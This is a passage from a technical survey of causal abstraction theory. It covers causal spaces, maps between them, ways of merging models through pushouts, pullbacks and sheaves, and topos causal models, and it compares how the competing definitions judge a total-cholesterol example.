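*Counterfactual spaces* extends the framework to questions about what would have happened otherwise. A *counterfactual causal space* is a causal space whose variables belong to two worlds, one factual and one counterfactual. An additional axiom rules out causal effects between worlds. If F is the set of factual variables, then

K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∩F}(ω, A) for every factual event A,

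and the same holds for the counterfactual world. The worlds can still be correlated, and the joint distribution determines how much they have in common.

In the main example, 62% of students pass an exam, and some attend a revision class beforehand. A student who skipped the class and failed has an 18% probability of passing in the counterfactual world without an intervention there, 20% if we learn that the student attends the class there, and 24% if someone forces the student to attend. In a standard structural model, the worlds share all background values, so a student who attended and passed would attend and pass again unless someone intervened. In this example, such a student passes again with probability 88%.

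Counterfactual causal spaces are as permissive as causal spaces. In the cholesterol model with equal effects, the probability of falling ill under both do(L=1, H=0) and do(L=0, H=1) was 0.4 or 0.16, depending on the background factors. A counterfactual causal space can assign this probability any value from 0 to 0.4, because the axioms require only that the risk in each world be 0.4.

Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, define effects for single outcomes and events instead of whole variables. The definitions are meant for data such as images and text, where a single pixel or word fragment means little but an event such as "this text is about politics" is meaningful. A setting ω of U has an active effect on an event A if K_U(ω, A) differs from P(A). In their example, travellers have to pay 1,000 Swiss francs for an accident with probability 0.00625.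 Making them buy insurance changes this probability to 0, and preventing them from buying it changes it to 0.015, so both interventions have an active effect.

The test for an active effect always uses the observed distribution as its baseline, not a control group, which can give odd results. In the cholesterol model with equal effects, setting the total to 1 gives a risk of 0.4, the same as in the population, so it counts as having no active effect. In the original model, setting the total to 1 does have an active effect, because (1,0) raises the risk to 0.6 and (0,1) lowers it to 0.2.

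Park and Zhou present their approach as an alternative way to study causes at a meaningful level, since it doesn't require an abstraction map or a second model. It can identify which detailed interventions change a high-level event, but researchers still need the detailed model to predict the results.

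## Maps between causal spaces

A causal space describes one system at one level of detail, so relating two levels requires a map between two spaces. In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) base such maps on those used in probability theory, where a function or Markov kernel takes a distribution on one space to a distribution on another. Their maps must also carry over the causal kernels. Some are abstractions, while others place a small system inside a larger one.

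### A kernel and a map on variables

Let T¹ and T² be the sets of variables of two causal spaces. A *causal transformation* from the first space to the second consists of a Markov kernel κ and a function ρ. κ maps each outcome of the first space to a probability distribution over outcomes of the second, and ρ maps each variable in T¹ to a variable in T². For a set S of variables in the image of ρ, let R be the set of all variables that ρ maps into S. In the cholesterol example, ρ maps L and H to T, so R = {L, H} for S = {T}.

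The pair (κ, ρ) must be *admissible*, meaning that for every such S and every event A about S, the probability κ(ω, A) depends only on the values of the variables in R at the outcome ω. For example, the translated total may depend on LDL and HDL, but not on whether the person is ill.

Since ρ maps each low-level variable to only one high-level variable, clusters cannot overlap. This rules out one of the abstractions that Beckers and Halpern accept. Its low-level model is a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and its high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Pixels in the upper left quarter count toward both numbers, so no ρ can represent this abstraction.

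There are two further conditions. *Distributional consistency* requires that

∫ P¹(dω) κ(ω, A) = P²(A)

for every event A. Drawing an outcome from the first space and translating it must give the observed distribution of the second space.

*Interventional consistency* requires that

∫ K¹_R(ω, dω′) κ(ω′, A) = ∫ κ(ω, dω′) K²_S(ω′, A)

for every S that ρ reaches, every outcome ω, and every event A about variables that ρ reaches. On the left, an experimenter sets the cluster R to its values in ω, and κ translates the result. On the right, κ translates ω first, and the experimenter then sets S to its translated values. This is the consistency square again, with one square for each S. If S is empty, both kernels are the observed distributions, so distributional consistency adds something only for variables that ρ does not reach.

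Unlike an exact transformation, a causal transformation needs no separate map for interventions, and the squares must commute for every S.

### Abstractions, inclusions and products

Buchholz and colleagues call a transformation an *abstraction* if ρ is surjective, so that every high-level variable has a cluster. It is a *perfect abstraction* if κ is also an ordinary function f that reaches every high-level outcome. Interventional consistency then simplifies to

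K¹_R(ω, f⁻¹(A)) = K²_S(f(ω), A),

where f⁻¹(A) is the set of low-level outcomes that f sends into A.

A perfect abstraction can leave out a variable, but ρ must still assign that variable to a cluster, and the choice can determine whether the squares commute. For example, suppose f ignores tar in the chain smoking → tar → cancer. If tar shares a cluster with smoking, an intervention on that cluster sets both, and the square fails to commute because the risk of cancer depends on the value of tar. The same grouping worked in FinMod because an intervention kernel supplied the usual amount of tar. If tar shares a cluster with cancer instead, every square commutes, because setting smoking alone lets tar respond as usual, and setting tar and cancer together has no effect on smoking.

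A common cause is harder to remove. Suppose a gene influences both smoking and cancer. If the gene shares a cluster with smoking, its value affects cancer after an intervention on that cluster. If the gene shares a cluster with cancer, its value affects smoking. Neither choice gives a perfect abstraction onto smoking and cancer alone.

However, Buchholz and colleagues show that a map exists in the other direction. For any acyclic structural model with real-valued variables, the causal space for some of the variables has an *inclusion* into the space for all of them. Here ρ sends each variable to itself, and κ keeps the known values and draws the missing ones from their conditional distribution given the known ones. In their example, the small space contains only X and Y, and the large one adds a common cause of both and a mediator of X's effect on Y.

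Inclusions show why interventional consistency covers only events about variables that ρ reaches. Suppose we include the space for LDL and heart disease in the full cholesterol model. κ then draws each person's HDL level from its distribution among people with the same LDL level and disease status. If an experimenter imposes the disease on everyone, κ gives 60% of people high HDL. The true figure is still 50%, because disease does not affect HDL. The inclusion gives the correct distribution of LDL and disease under every intervention, but not of HDL.

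The simplest inclusions are into a *product* of two causal spaces, which places two unrelated systems side by side. Its kernels multiply:

K_(S¹∪S²)((ω₁, ω₂), A₁ × A₂) = K¹_S¹(ω₁, A₁) K²_S²(ω₂, A₂),

where S¹ and S² are sets of variables from the two systems. Neither system has any causal effect on the other, and learning about one reveals nothing about the other. Two patients with no common causes form a product. Ice cream sales and shark attacks do not, since they are correlated. To include one patient in the product, κ keeps that patient's values and draws the other's from the observed distribution.

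### A Gaussian abstraction

The main example of a perfect abstraction in the paper has four low-level variables:

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = N₂, Y₁ = 3X₁ + X₂ + U₁, Y₂ = X₂ + U₂.

The four noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The high-level variables are X = X₁ + X₂ and Y = Y₁ + 2Y₂, and the high-level model is

X = N, Y = 3X + U,

where N has variance 2 and U has variance 5.

To check the observed distribution, substitute the equations for Y₁ and Y₂:

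Y₁ + 2Y₂ = 3X₁ + 3X₂ + U₁ + 2U₂.

The variance of X₁ + X₂ is 1 + 1 = 2. The variance of Y₁ + 2Y₂ is 9 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 23, and the covariance of the two sums is 3 + 3 = 6. In the high-level model, the variance of Y is 9 × 2 + 5 = 23 and its covariance with X is 3 × 2 = 6. Both distributions are Gaussian with mean 0 and have the same variances and covariance, so they are equal.

Setting X₁ and X₂ to x₁ and x₂ makes Y₁ + 2Y₂ Gaussian with mean 3(x₁ + x₂) and variance 5, by the same formula. In the high-level model, Y has the distribution N(3x, 5) under do(X=x), so the two distributions match if x = x₁ + x₂. Setting Y₁ and Y₂ leaves X₁ + X₂ with mean 0 and variance 2, and setting Y leaves X with the same mean and variance. Setting all four variables leaves none to predict.

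The match depends on the coefficients. The effects of X₁ and X₂ on Y₁ + cY₂ are 3 and 1 + c, which are equal only when c = 2. With the plain sum Y₁ + Y₂, raising X by 1 would raise Y by 3 or 2, depending on which component changed.

The abstraction fails if the coefficient of X₂ in the equation for Y₁ is 1.1 instead of 1. The observed distribution still fits a high-level linear model well, with slope 3.05 and noise variance 5.005, but (x₁, x₂) = (1, 0) leads to a mean of 3 for Y, while (0, 1) leads to 3.1. The definition has no counterpart to Rischel and Weichwald's error, so it rejects this small mismatch just as it would reject a large one.

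The assumption that all the distributions are Gaussian, which Buchholz and colleagues call crucial here, is needed only if the high-level noise has to be Gaussian. If U₁ and U₂ were uniform, the high-level noise would be distributed as U₁ + 2U₂, and every square would still commute. The calculation for do(X₁=x₁, X₂=x₂) uses only the equal coefficients and the fact that the intervention does not change U₁ or U₂.

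### At most one high-level model

Once a modeller has chosen ρ and a surjective function f, at most one causal space on the high-level variables makes them a perfect abstraction. The simplified equation determines every value K²_S(f(ω), A) from the low-level kernels, and because f is surjective, these values cover every high-level outcome. The high-level observed distribution is also fixed, because it must be the image of the low-level one under f.

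Such a space need not exist. For one to exist, any two low-level outcomes that give S the same high-level values must have the same high-level results when an experimenter sets R to its values in either outcome. If this holds, along with a technical condition for continuous variables, the equation defines a valid causal space. If κ is random, the kernels for variables that ρ reaches are unique only up to a set of outcomes that has probability 0 without intervention.

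Under a perfect abstraction, if one cluster has no causal effect on another, the same is true of the corresponding high-level variables, and every active high-level effect corresponds to an active low-level effect. Perfect abstractions also preserve sources, so if one cluster is a source of another, its high-level variable can also stand in for a randomized treatment. The converses fail because a high-level space with a single outcome is a perfect abstraction of every low-level space but contains no effects.

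Inclusions preserve active effects, but the larger space can have effects that the smaller space lacks. For example, let M = X + noise and Y = M − X + noise. In the space for X and Y, X has no effect on Y because its direct effect cancels its effect through M. In the full space, X has a dormant effect on Y, which appears when an experimenter holds M fixed.

### Total cholesterol

For total cholesterol, f(l,h,d) = (l+h, d), and ρ sends L and H to T and D to itself. The pair is admissible, and the T → D model has the right observed distribution. But interventional consistency for S = {T} requires

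K²_T(1, ill) = 0.6 and K²_T(1, ill) = 0.2,

since (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total. No causal space on T and D satisfies both equations. The axioms let a modeller put any number there, with no need for it to agree with the observed risk, but they still allow only one number.

Making κ random does not help. Suppose κ leaves D unchanged and sends the pair (1,0) sometimes to T = 1 and sometimes to T = 2. By admissibility, the choice between these totals does not depend on D. After an experimenter sets the pair to (1,0), the risk is therefore 0.6 among people assigned either total, so consistency requires a risk of 0.6 under both do(T=1) and do(T=2). Two pairs with different risks therefore cannot share a total. Since all four pairs have different risks, T would need at least four values. Buchholz and colleagues list random maps as an advantage over exact transformations, but here they do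 not allow any more states to be merged. They are mainly useful for inclusions.

A map from T to pairs would help by specifying how doctors bring about a total of 1. Buchholz and colleagues leave out such maps, which split one variable into several. They note that ρ would have to send a variable to a set of variables, and they expect these maps to have fewer uses.

If LDL and HDL have equal effects, the summing map is a perfect abstraction. It also translates random interventions. Whatever distribution an experimenter gives (L,H), the corresponding high-level intervention gives T the distribution of L+H. This translation gives do(L=0) a high-level counterpart, as Lorenz and Tull's general interventions do.

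### When transformations compose

Suppose (κ₁, ρ₁) leads from a first space to a second, and (κ₂, ρ₂) from the second to a third. If the first map is an abstraction, the composite is a causal transformation. Let S be a set of variables in the third space, S′ the variables that ρ₂ sends into S, and S″ the variables that ρ₁ sends into S′. With kernels composed from right to left, the proof is

K³_S ∘ κ₂ ∘ κ₁ = κ₂ ∘ K²_S′ ∘ κ₁ = κ₂ ∘ κ₁ ∘ K¹_S″.

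Each step uses one of the two consistency conditions. The second step is valid only if the image of ρ₁ contains every variable in S′, which holds whenever ρ₁ is surjective.

Without this assumption, composition can fail. Let Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One causal transformation includes the space for (X₁, Y) in the space for (X₁, X₂, Y). Another, a perfect abstraction, maps the space for (X₁, X₂, Y) to the space for (X₁ + X₂, Y). Their composite is not a causal transformation.

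The inclusion has to supply a value for X₂. Given x₁ and y, it draws this value from a Gaussian with mean (y − x₁)/2 and variance 1/2, so the translated sum X₁ + X₂ has mean (x₁ + y)/2. For x₁ = 0, this mean is 0 if y = 0 and 2 if y = 4. But ρ sends only X₁ to the sum, so the sum must not depend on y, and the composite is therefore not admissible.

Interventional consistency also fails. If an experimenter sets X₁ to 0 and then translates the result, the sum has mean 0, whatever the earlier value y of Y. If the experimenter translates first, the sum has mean y/2, and setting it to its translated value preserves this dependence on y.

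Composition fails here because the abstraction merges X₂, which the inclusion added, with the original variable X₁. If the second map never merges an added variable with an original one, the proof above still works. Two inclusions that keep all variables separate therefore compose.

The composite of two abstractions is an abstraction, and so is the identity map. Causal spaces and abstractions therefore form a category, as causal models and abstractions do in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. Causal spaces with all causal transformations do not form a category, because some transformations have no composite even when the target of one is the source of the next. Buchholz and colleagues leave a proper categorical treatment to future work. It would have to restrict the inclusions or change the conditions they satisfy.

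### Can probabilities hide differences between models?

Beckers and Halpern rejected exact transformations partly because they can connect unrelated models. In their example, each of two deterministic models has one background setting with probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, so only one state of each model ever occurs. If τ sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other, regardless of how either would behave in any other state.

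Their first remedy was the *uniform transformation*. It requires that for every distribution of the low-level background factors, some distribution of the high-level ones makes the transformation exact, so a lucky choice of probabilities is not enough.

Buchholz and colleagues reply that the objection does not apply to causal spaces. In a structural model, the observed distribution and the effects of interventions both come from the distribution of the background factors. In a causal space, the modeller specifies these two separately, and interventional consistency has to hold whatever the observed distribution is. The consistency condition also covers all interventions on clusters, not just a chosen list.

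The reply works for another of Beckers and Halpern's examples. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other the two are independent. The first model allows interventions only on X₁, while the second allows only those that set both variables to the same value. Matching these interventions with each other makes each model a uniform transformation of the other, with τ as the identity. But if κ and ρ are identities, a causal transformation has to compare do(X₁=1) in the two models, and the results differ.

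But the example with unrelated models carries over to causal spaces. Suppose that in one space a switch controls a lamp, and both are off unless someone intervenes. In another space, a window and a door are closed unless someone intervenes, and neither affects the other. Let ρ send the switch to the window and the lamp to the door, and let κ send every outcome to "both closed". If someone turns on the switch, the lamp lights up, and κ translates the result as "both closed". If one translates first, the intervention becomes closing the window, which is already closed, so the result is again "both closed". All the squares commute. A constant map in the opposite direction works too, so each space is an abstraction of the other under the definition.

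Buchholz and colleagues themselves observe that interventional consistency does not restrict the second space's kernels at outcomes outside the support of its observed distribution. Under the constant map, "window open" is such an outcome, so opening the window could have any effect. In a perfect abstraction, the function f has to reach every outcome, including "window open", so the low-level kernels determine the effect of opening it. The reply would therefore be stronger if it were limited to perfect abstractions.

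Two structural models can differ even when there is a perfect abstraction between them. Let X be a treatment and Y recovery, and let X and a background factor U be independent fair coin flips. In the first model, Y = U, so treatment has no effect. In the second, Y = U for untreated people and Y = 1 − U for treated people, so treatment reverses everyone's outcome. In both models, half of all people recover, with or without treatment. The models therefore have the same causal space, and the identity is a perfect abstraction between them. But if U were 1 for 90% of people, treatment would lower the recovery rate from 90% to 10% in the second model and leave it at 90% in the first. A uniform transformation must work for every distribution of U, so taking τ to be the identity does not give one between these models.

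When Park and colleagues turn a structural model into a causal space, they compute every causal kernel from the distribution of the background factors, which is the distribution Beckers and Halpern were worried about. The kernels therefore still depend on that distribution, even though they are separate from the observed distribution.

Buchholz and colleagues also argue that a transformation of causal spaces should depend on probabilities, because probabilities are the basic objects of the theory. On this view, the two treatment models are the same because they give the same probabilities under every intervention in the population at hand. The position is consistent, but it means that causal spaces leave out the difference between the models rather than prevent probabilities from hiding it. The counterfactual causal spaces of Park and colleagues can represent this difference. If a person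 receives the treatment in one world and not in the other, the outcomes always match under the first model and never match under the second. Two models that differ only for background values of probability 0 would still look identical.

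## Relating many models at once

Composition is enough to relate models that form a single chain from detailed to coarse. But often several models describe overlapping parts of one system, and none is an abstraction of another. For example, one research group may study how diet affects LDL while another studies how it affects HDL. Similarly, a single algorithm often captures only part of a neural network's reasoning, so *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses several. A modeller then needs to know whether the models fit into one larger model, and whether there is only one way to fit them.

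### Pushouts and pullbacks

In *One Model to Rule Them All*, Englberger and Dhami define two categories of causal Bayesian networks, whose arrows are maps that commute with interventions. In the category of submodels, the maps are injective and place a submodel inside a larger model. Merging two models that share a submodel is a *pushout* in this category. In the category of abstractions, the maps are surjective and represent abstractions, and merging two models that share an abstraction is a *pullback*.

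Suppose models A and B both contain a model S. Their pushout is a model P that contains A and B, joined along S, and adds nothing else. "Adds nothing else" means that for any other model that contains A and B joined along S, exactly one map from P into it agrees with the maps from A and B.

For example, let S contain only diet, A be diet → L, and B be diet → H. The natural merged model is L ← diet → H. If a rich diet leads to high LDL with probability 0.8 and to high HDL with probability 0.6, then in the merged model both are high in 48% of people on a rich diet.

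Whether this model is a pushout depends on what counts as a submodel. If a submodel must include all parents of its variables and keep their mechanisms, the share with both L and H high is 48% in every network that contains A and B, and the pushout exists. If a submodel only has to predict the effects of interventions on its own variables correctly, A and B are also submodels of networks in which a gene affects both L and H, and the share with both high can be anything from 40% to 60%. No single model maps into all of these networks, so there is no pushout.

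A pullback is a pushout with the arrows reversed. If A and B share an abstraction S, their pullback is a model P with abstractions onto A and B that agree when composed with the maps to S. Any other such model has exactly one compatible map to P. Each state of P pairs a state of A with a state of B that has the same image in S.

Let A be the cholesterol model with equal effects, so that T → D is an abstraction of it. Let B keep T but divide illness into mild and severe, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. A and B fully determine the merged model, which contains L, H and the three disease states. Since B's mechanism depends only on the total, (L, H) = (1,0) and (0,1) must both lead to mild disease with probability 0.3 and severe disease with probability 0.1.

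The merger fails if B instead divides the total by source, with one unit from food and one from the liver, each equally likely to be present or absent. Among people with T = 1, half have high LDL in A, and half have cholesterol from food in B. The share with both can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and each share gives a model with abstractions onto A and B. Since abstractions preserve the observed distribution, these models cannot all map to the same P, so no pullback exists. A modeller could assume that type and source are independent given the total, which makes the share 1/4, but neither A nor B implies this independence.

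Englberger and Dhami prove that the merged models exist if certain topological conditions and conditions on the variables' domains (their sets of values) both hold. The examples show why such a theorem needs conditions, since the shared part must determine how the added parts relate to each other. If it does, one can write down the merged model of two small networks directly, but otherwise the theory provides no way to choose among the candidates.

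*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) defines a merger of two compatible structural models without using category theory. It proves that interventions on either expert's variables have the same effects on that expert's variables as before the merger.

### Merging data at different resolutions

In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) start from Rischel's definition of abstraction and drop the requirement that every high-level variable have a low-level counterpart, so a detailed model can describe just one part of a coarse model. They also give a procedure for merging datasets.

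In the paper's example, one team models hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another models wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The target model has variables for humans, predators, deer and squirrels. The algorithm translates each dataset into the target's variables, for instance by adding red deer and fallow deer together. It then stacks the datasets and fills in the missing values with a standard statistical method.

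Schooltink and Zennaro simulated 2,000 samples from the first model and 4,000 from the second, and estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second and 0.22 with both. They credit the improvement to the additional samples, but sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger dataset gave a worse estimate than the smaller one.

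They also estimate the joint distribution of predators and humans, although no dataset includes both. The result depends on how the algorithm fills in the missing values, much as the figure of 48% depended on an assumption about LDL and HDL. Schooltink and Zennaro show that several target models can be consistent with all the detailed ones. They conjecture that the target is unique if at least one detailed model constrains each causal or confounding arrow.

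### Causal models without graphs

Researchers often have data from two levels of a system but do not know either causal graph. For such cases, *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a functor from a category with only two objects joined by one arrow. The functor sends the first object to the probability space of the background factors and the second to that of the variables of interest. It sends the arrow to the function m that computes all these variables from the background factors. In the cholesterol model, m takes (u_L, u_H, u_D) to (l, h, d).

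An abstraction is a natural transformation between two such functors. It consists of a map α_U between background factors and a map α_V between variables such that

α_V ∘ m_L = m_H ∘ α_U,

where m_L and m_H belong to the low-level and high-level models.

Unlike the functor in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, this one has no separate box for each mechanism, so it can lose information about interventions. Suppose U is a coin flip, and one model sets X = U, Y = X and Z = Y, while a second model is identical except that Z = X. Both map u to (u, u, u), so they are the same functor. But after do(Y=1), Z is always 1 in the first model and still a coin flip in the second.

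The single square is also too easy to satisfy. It can commute even for the original cholesterol model and T → D, because α_U can hide the difference in risk between (1,0) and (0,1) by rescaling u_D, the uniform number that determines who falls ill. For people with high LDL alone, α_U maps the numbers below 0.6 evenly onto those below 0.4, and the rest onto the rest. For people with high HDL alone, it does the same with the numbers below 0.2. The new number is uniform among people with T = 1 and is below 0.4 exactly when the person is ill, so the square commutes. One could exclude this translation by requiring α_U to rescale u_D without using u_L or u_H.

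D'Acunto and colleagues treat agreement about interventions as a separate requirement. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) expresses this requirement as additional squares, one set for each high-level intervention. It represents an intervention as a map from old states to new ones. The map recovers the background factors from a state, then recomputes the state under the intervention. For example, let X = U₁ and Y = 2X + U₂. The state (X, Y) = (1, 5) implies U₂ = 3, so do(X=3) maps it to (3, 9).

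This construction requires m to be invertible, as it is in many models with additive noise. In the cholesterol model m is not invertible, since knowing that someone is ill is not enough to determine u_D. It is not invertible in the example with X, Y and Z either, because most combinations of values never occur.

### The semantic embedding principle

Since D'Acunto and colleagues want to learn abstractions without interventional data, they need another restriction on α_V. Their *semantic embedding principle* requires a map β from high-level to low-level values such that

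α_V ∘ β = id.

Translating a coarse state into a detailed one and back must return the original state. The reverse round trip may lose detail.

For finite variables the principle excludes very little, because every surjective function has such a β. For total cholesterol, β can send T = 1 to (1,0), whose total is 1, even when LDL and HDL have different effects.

The principle is more restrictive in the linear case, where α_V is a matrix Vᵀ. D'Acunto and colleagues require VᵀV to be the identity matrix, so that V itself serves as β. The sum of two variables then becomes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and V maps a coarse value y back to (y/√2, y/√2). The requirement also limits the variance a coarse variable can have. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with variances 1 and 4, a single coarse variable must have a variance between 1 and 4.

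The learning algorithms search for a V that makes the summarized low-level distribution match the high-level one. They also use any prior knowledge of the clusters. In a brain study, for instance, each region's location determines its lobe. D'Acunto and colleagues report good performance on synthetic and brain data.

But a perfect match between distributions does not identify the right abstraction. If the coarse variable in the example is Gaussian with variance 2.5, and x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with mean 0, then (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 fit equally well. If some outcome depends on x₁ + x₂, only the sum preserves the effect. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is not unique and that only the true abstraction guarantees agreement about interventions. Their procedure is practical, but its causal conclusions depend on prior knowledge that cannot be learned from the data.

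### Sheaves and networks of models

D'Acunto and Battiloro call their view the *relativity of causal knowledge*. In their framework, each agent has its own model of a system, and two agents can exchange information if their models share an abstraction. The framework does not assume that there is one correct model.

They formalize it with a *network sheaf*, which assigns a space of distributions to each node and edge of a network, and maps each node's space to the space of every edge it touches. Nodes represent agents, edges represent shared abstractions, and the maps summarize an agent's distribution. A *global section* is a choice of one distribution for each agent such that any two agents joined by an edge have the same summary on that edge. A *cosheaf* has maps from edges to nodes, which translate a shared summary into an agent's own variables.

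In one example, agents A, B and C form a line. A and B share a variable X, which summarizes two of A's variables and B₁, B₂ and B₃. B and C share Y, which summarizes B₃, B₄ and B₅ and two of C's variables. Suppose all the maps use equal weights and satisfy VᵀV = 1. A value x from A then becomes x/√3 in each of B₁, B₂ and B₃. If B₄ and B₅ are 0, C receives Y = x/3. This information reaches C only through B₃, so without that overlap C would learn nothing about A. The result also depends on the path, since other agents in between would filter the information differently.

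*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) develops a special case, the *causal abstraction network*. Each edge connects a detailed model to a linear abstraction of it, and the two are compared in the detailed model's variables. The network is consistent if embedding a coarse model and abstracting it again leaves it unchanged, which holds exactly when every edge satisfies the semantic embedding principle.

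Global sections are harder to obtain. In the basic definition, the detailed distribution must equal the embedded coarse one. If the coarse variable is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, then x₁ must always equal x₂, so the detailed model contains no variation that the coarse one lacks. If the network also includes a model with (x₁ − x₂)/√2, then x₁ must equal −x₂ as well, and both must be 0. Yet both coarse variables can be computed for any distribution of x₁ and x₂, so a network of valid abstractions may lack a useful global section.

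D'Acunto and colleagues use linear algebra to determine this in advance. They combine the edge maps into one matrix, the *connection Laplacian*, whose kernel is the set of values that satisfy every edge. In a consistent, connected network whose coarsest model has h variables, the kernel has dimension h exactly when successive embeddings lead from the coarsest model to every other model.

The networks can also be learned from data, one edge at a time. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026) does this for Gaussian models, and D'Acunto and colleagues extend the method to mixtures of Gaussians. In a financial application with five trading agents, they used real returns of industry portfolios at two levels of aggregation to construct a network with known abstractions. They then generated a global section from this network and recovered the network from it with high precision.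 Since the data satisfied the assumptions by construction, this tests the learning algorithm, not whether markets have such a structure.

### Topos causal models

*Universal Causal Inference in a Topos* (Mahadevan, 2025) also treats a causal model as a function from background factors to variables, and the arrows between models are again commuting squares. Its main result is that these models form a *topos*, a category that supports the usual operations on sets. *Topos Causal Models* (2025) presents pullbacks and related constructions as new ways to combine causal models.

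Pullbacks always exist in a topos. Even the two models that divide total cholesterol by type and by source have one, because Mahadevan's functions don't include probabilities. The cholesterol part of the pullback contains the six combinations of type and source that agree on the total, but not their probabilities. Four binary variables would have 16 combinations, and only these six are in the pullback, so an experimenter could not set the four variables freely. The topos guarantees a combined function, but not a combined model with separate variables and mechanisms.

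Mahadevan represents interventions with the topos's *subobject classifier*, treating the model after do(X=x) as a submodel of the original. The classifier is an object of truth values, and every subobject, the counterpart of a subset, corresponds to exactly one map into the classifier. For sets, the truth values are "in" and "out". Causal models have a third value, for background settings that lie outside a submodel but produce an outcome inside it.

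*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (Sargsyan, 2026) shows that this does not work as stated. An intervention changes a mechanism but keeps the same background factors and variables. If the maps between the original and intervened models leave all values unchanged, the square commutes only if the models are equal. Keeping only the background settings for which X already equals x does give a submodel, but it represents conditioning rather than intervention. In the cholesterol model, for example, it would wrongly make do(D=1) evidence of high LDL.

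Sargsyan formalized part of the theory in the proof assistant Cubical Agda. In that version, the classifier identifies the value that an intervention imposes, and probability kernels determine the intervention's effects. The topos thus provides a logic for statements about interventions but not a new way to compute their effects.

### When every pair fits but the whole does not

Mahadevan uses sheaves in the hope of assembling local mechanisms into a unique global function. Sargsyan notes that Mahadevan does not prove that such a function exists. Sargsyan also gives a counterexample with three sets of local data.

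Suppose that three studies each measure a different pair of the binary variables A, B and C. Each study finds that its two variables always differ and that each variable takes each value half the time, so the studies agree on every variable they share. Any two of the studies are compatible, but A ≠ B and B ≠ C together imply A = C, and the third study found A ≠ C. No joint distribution of the three variables therefore matches all the data. This kind of failure requires at least three studies, so checking models in pairs cannot detect it.

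A simple test for relations of this form labels each pair 1 if its variables always differ and 0 if they are always equal, then adds the labels around every loop. If any sum is odd, no global assignment exists. The triangle has a sum of 3, so it fails. A loop of four variables in which neighbors always differ has a sum of 4, and its variables can alternate between 0 and 1. More general versions of the test can miss a conflict, so passing them does not prove that a global model exists.

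## How the definitions compare with each other and with the τ-based ones

Nearly all the definitions come down to one equation. Let P_L be the kernel that gives the low-level model's response to an intervention, P_H the corresponding high-level kernel, and τ the abstraction map. The consistency square is then

τ ∘ P_L = P_H ∘ τ.

Both sides take a low-level setting of the intervened variables as input. Rischel and Weichwald start from a high-level setting instead, so they need an intervention kernel i to reach the low level:

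τ ∘ P_L ∘ i = P_H.

Their equation follows from the consistency square if i uses only settings that τ maps back to the intended value. Then τ ∘ i is the identity, so τ ∘ P_L ∘ i = P_H ∘ τ ∘ i = P_H. The converse fails because i can average over settings with different effects.

### Four choices

The definitions differ in which interventions they test, the direction of their maps, which maps may be random, and whether the match must be exact. In the table, "up" means from the low level to the high level.

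| Definition | Interventions tested | Direction of maps | Random maps | Match | Continuous variables | Cycles | Composition | Total cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | chosen list | values and interventions up | none | exact | yes | yes, with unique solutions | yes | accepts without the mixed settings |
| Constructive abstraction | all settings of whole clusters | values up | none | exact | yes | no | yes | rejects |
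| Rischel and Weichwald | all high-level do-interventions, averaged over implementations | values up, interventions down | intervention kernel | error measured | no | no | yes, errors at most add | error from 0 to 0.19 |
| Otsuka and Saigo | all sets of high-level variables | diagrams and values up | translations of values | exact | in principle | no | yes | rejects |
| Englberger and Dhami, corrected | all do-interventions, through the mechanisms | diagrams down, values up | none | exact | yes | no | yes | rejects |
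| Lorenz and Tull, query-based | chosen list of queries | values up, queries down or up | none | exact | in principle | no | yes, if the lists match | depends on the list |
| Buchholz and colleagues | all settings of whole clusters | variables and values up | κ, except in perfect abstractions | exact | yes, and continuous time | yes | if the first map is an abstraction | rejects |

"In principle" means that the definition uses only operations available in any Markov category, although its authors worked it out mainly for finite sets.

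Only exact transformations and causal spaces allow cycles. Exact transformations require the equations to have a unique solution under every intervention, while causal spaces have no equations to solve. The categorical definitions assume acyclic graphs because an output cannot feed back into an earlier box in a diagram read from bottom to top.

Lorenz and Tull sketch a way to add feedback. They run all the mechanisms of a deterministic model at once, as a single box from old values to new ones, and connect its outputs back to its inputs. The loop adds up the cases in which every variable keeps its value, so it counts the solutions of the equations. An acyclic model has exactly one solution for each input, and the loop gives the usual answer. But for binary variables, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, while X = Y and Y = 1 − X have none. The result is not a probability distribution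 in either case. A cyclic version of these definitions would therefore need a condition like the one Rubenstein and colleagues impose.

### Why the verdicts on total cholesterol differ

The definitions that reject the T → D model do so because they test every low-level setting separately, and the risks at (1,0) and (0,1) differ.

The definitions that can accept the model do not include this comparison. Exact transformations leave out the mixed settings, and so do query lists without do(T). Rischel and Weichwald average over the settings, as does the program that raises LDL in half the patients and HDL in the other half. The two-object functors of D'Acunto and colleagues accept the model because their basic square does not test interventions.

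For finite networks in which every low-level variable belongs to a cluster, a high-level model is a constructive abstraction, in the version that compares only kernels, if and only if Rischel and Weichwald's error is 0 for *every* intervention kernel that respects τ. The calculation at the start of this section shows that a constructive abstraction has error 0 for every such kernel. The converse uses kernels that carry out each high-level value in one fixed way, for example T = 1 always as (1,0). There is then nothing to average, so an error of 0 means that the square commutes at that setting. Repeating this for every setting gives the whole consistency square. The T → D model has error 0 only for the kernel that splits T = 1 equally between LDL and HDL.

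So one verdict is about whether a prediction holds for every way of reaching T = 1, and the other is only about whether it holds on average over a known mix of diets.

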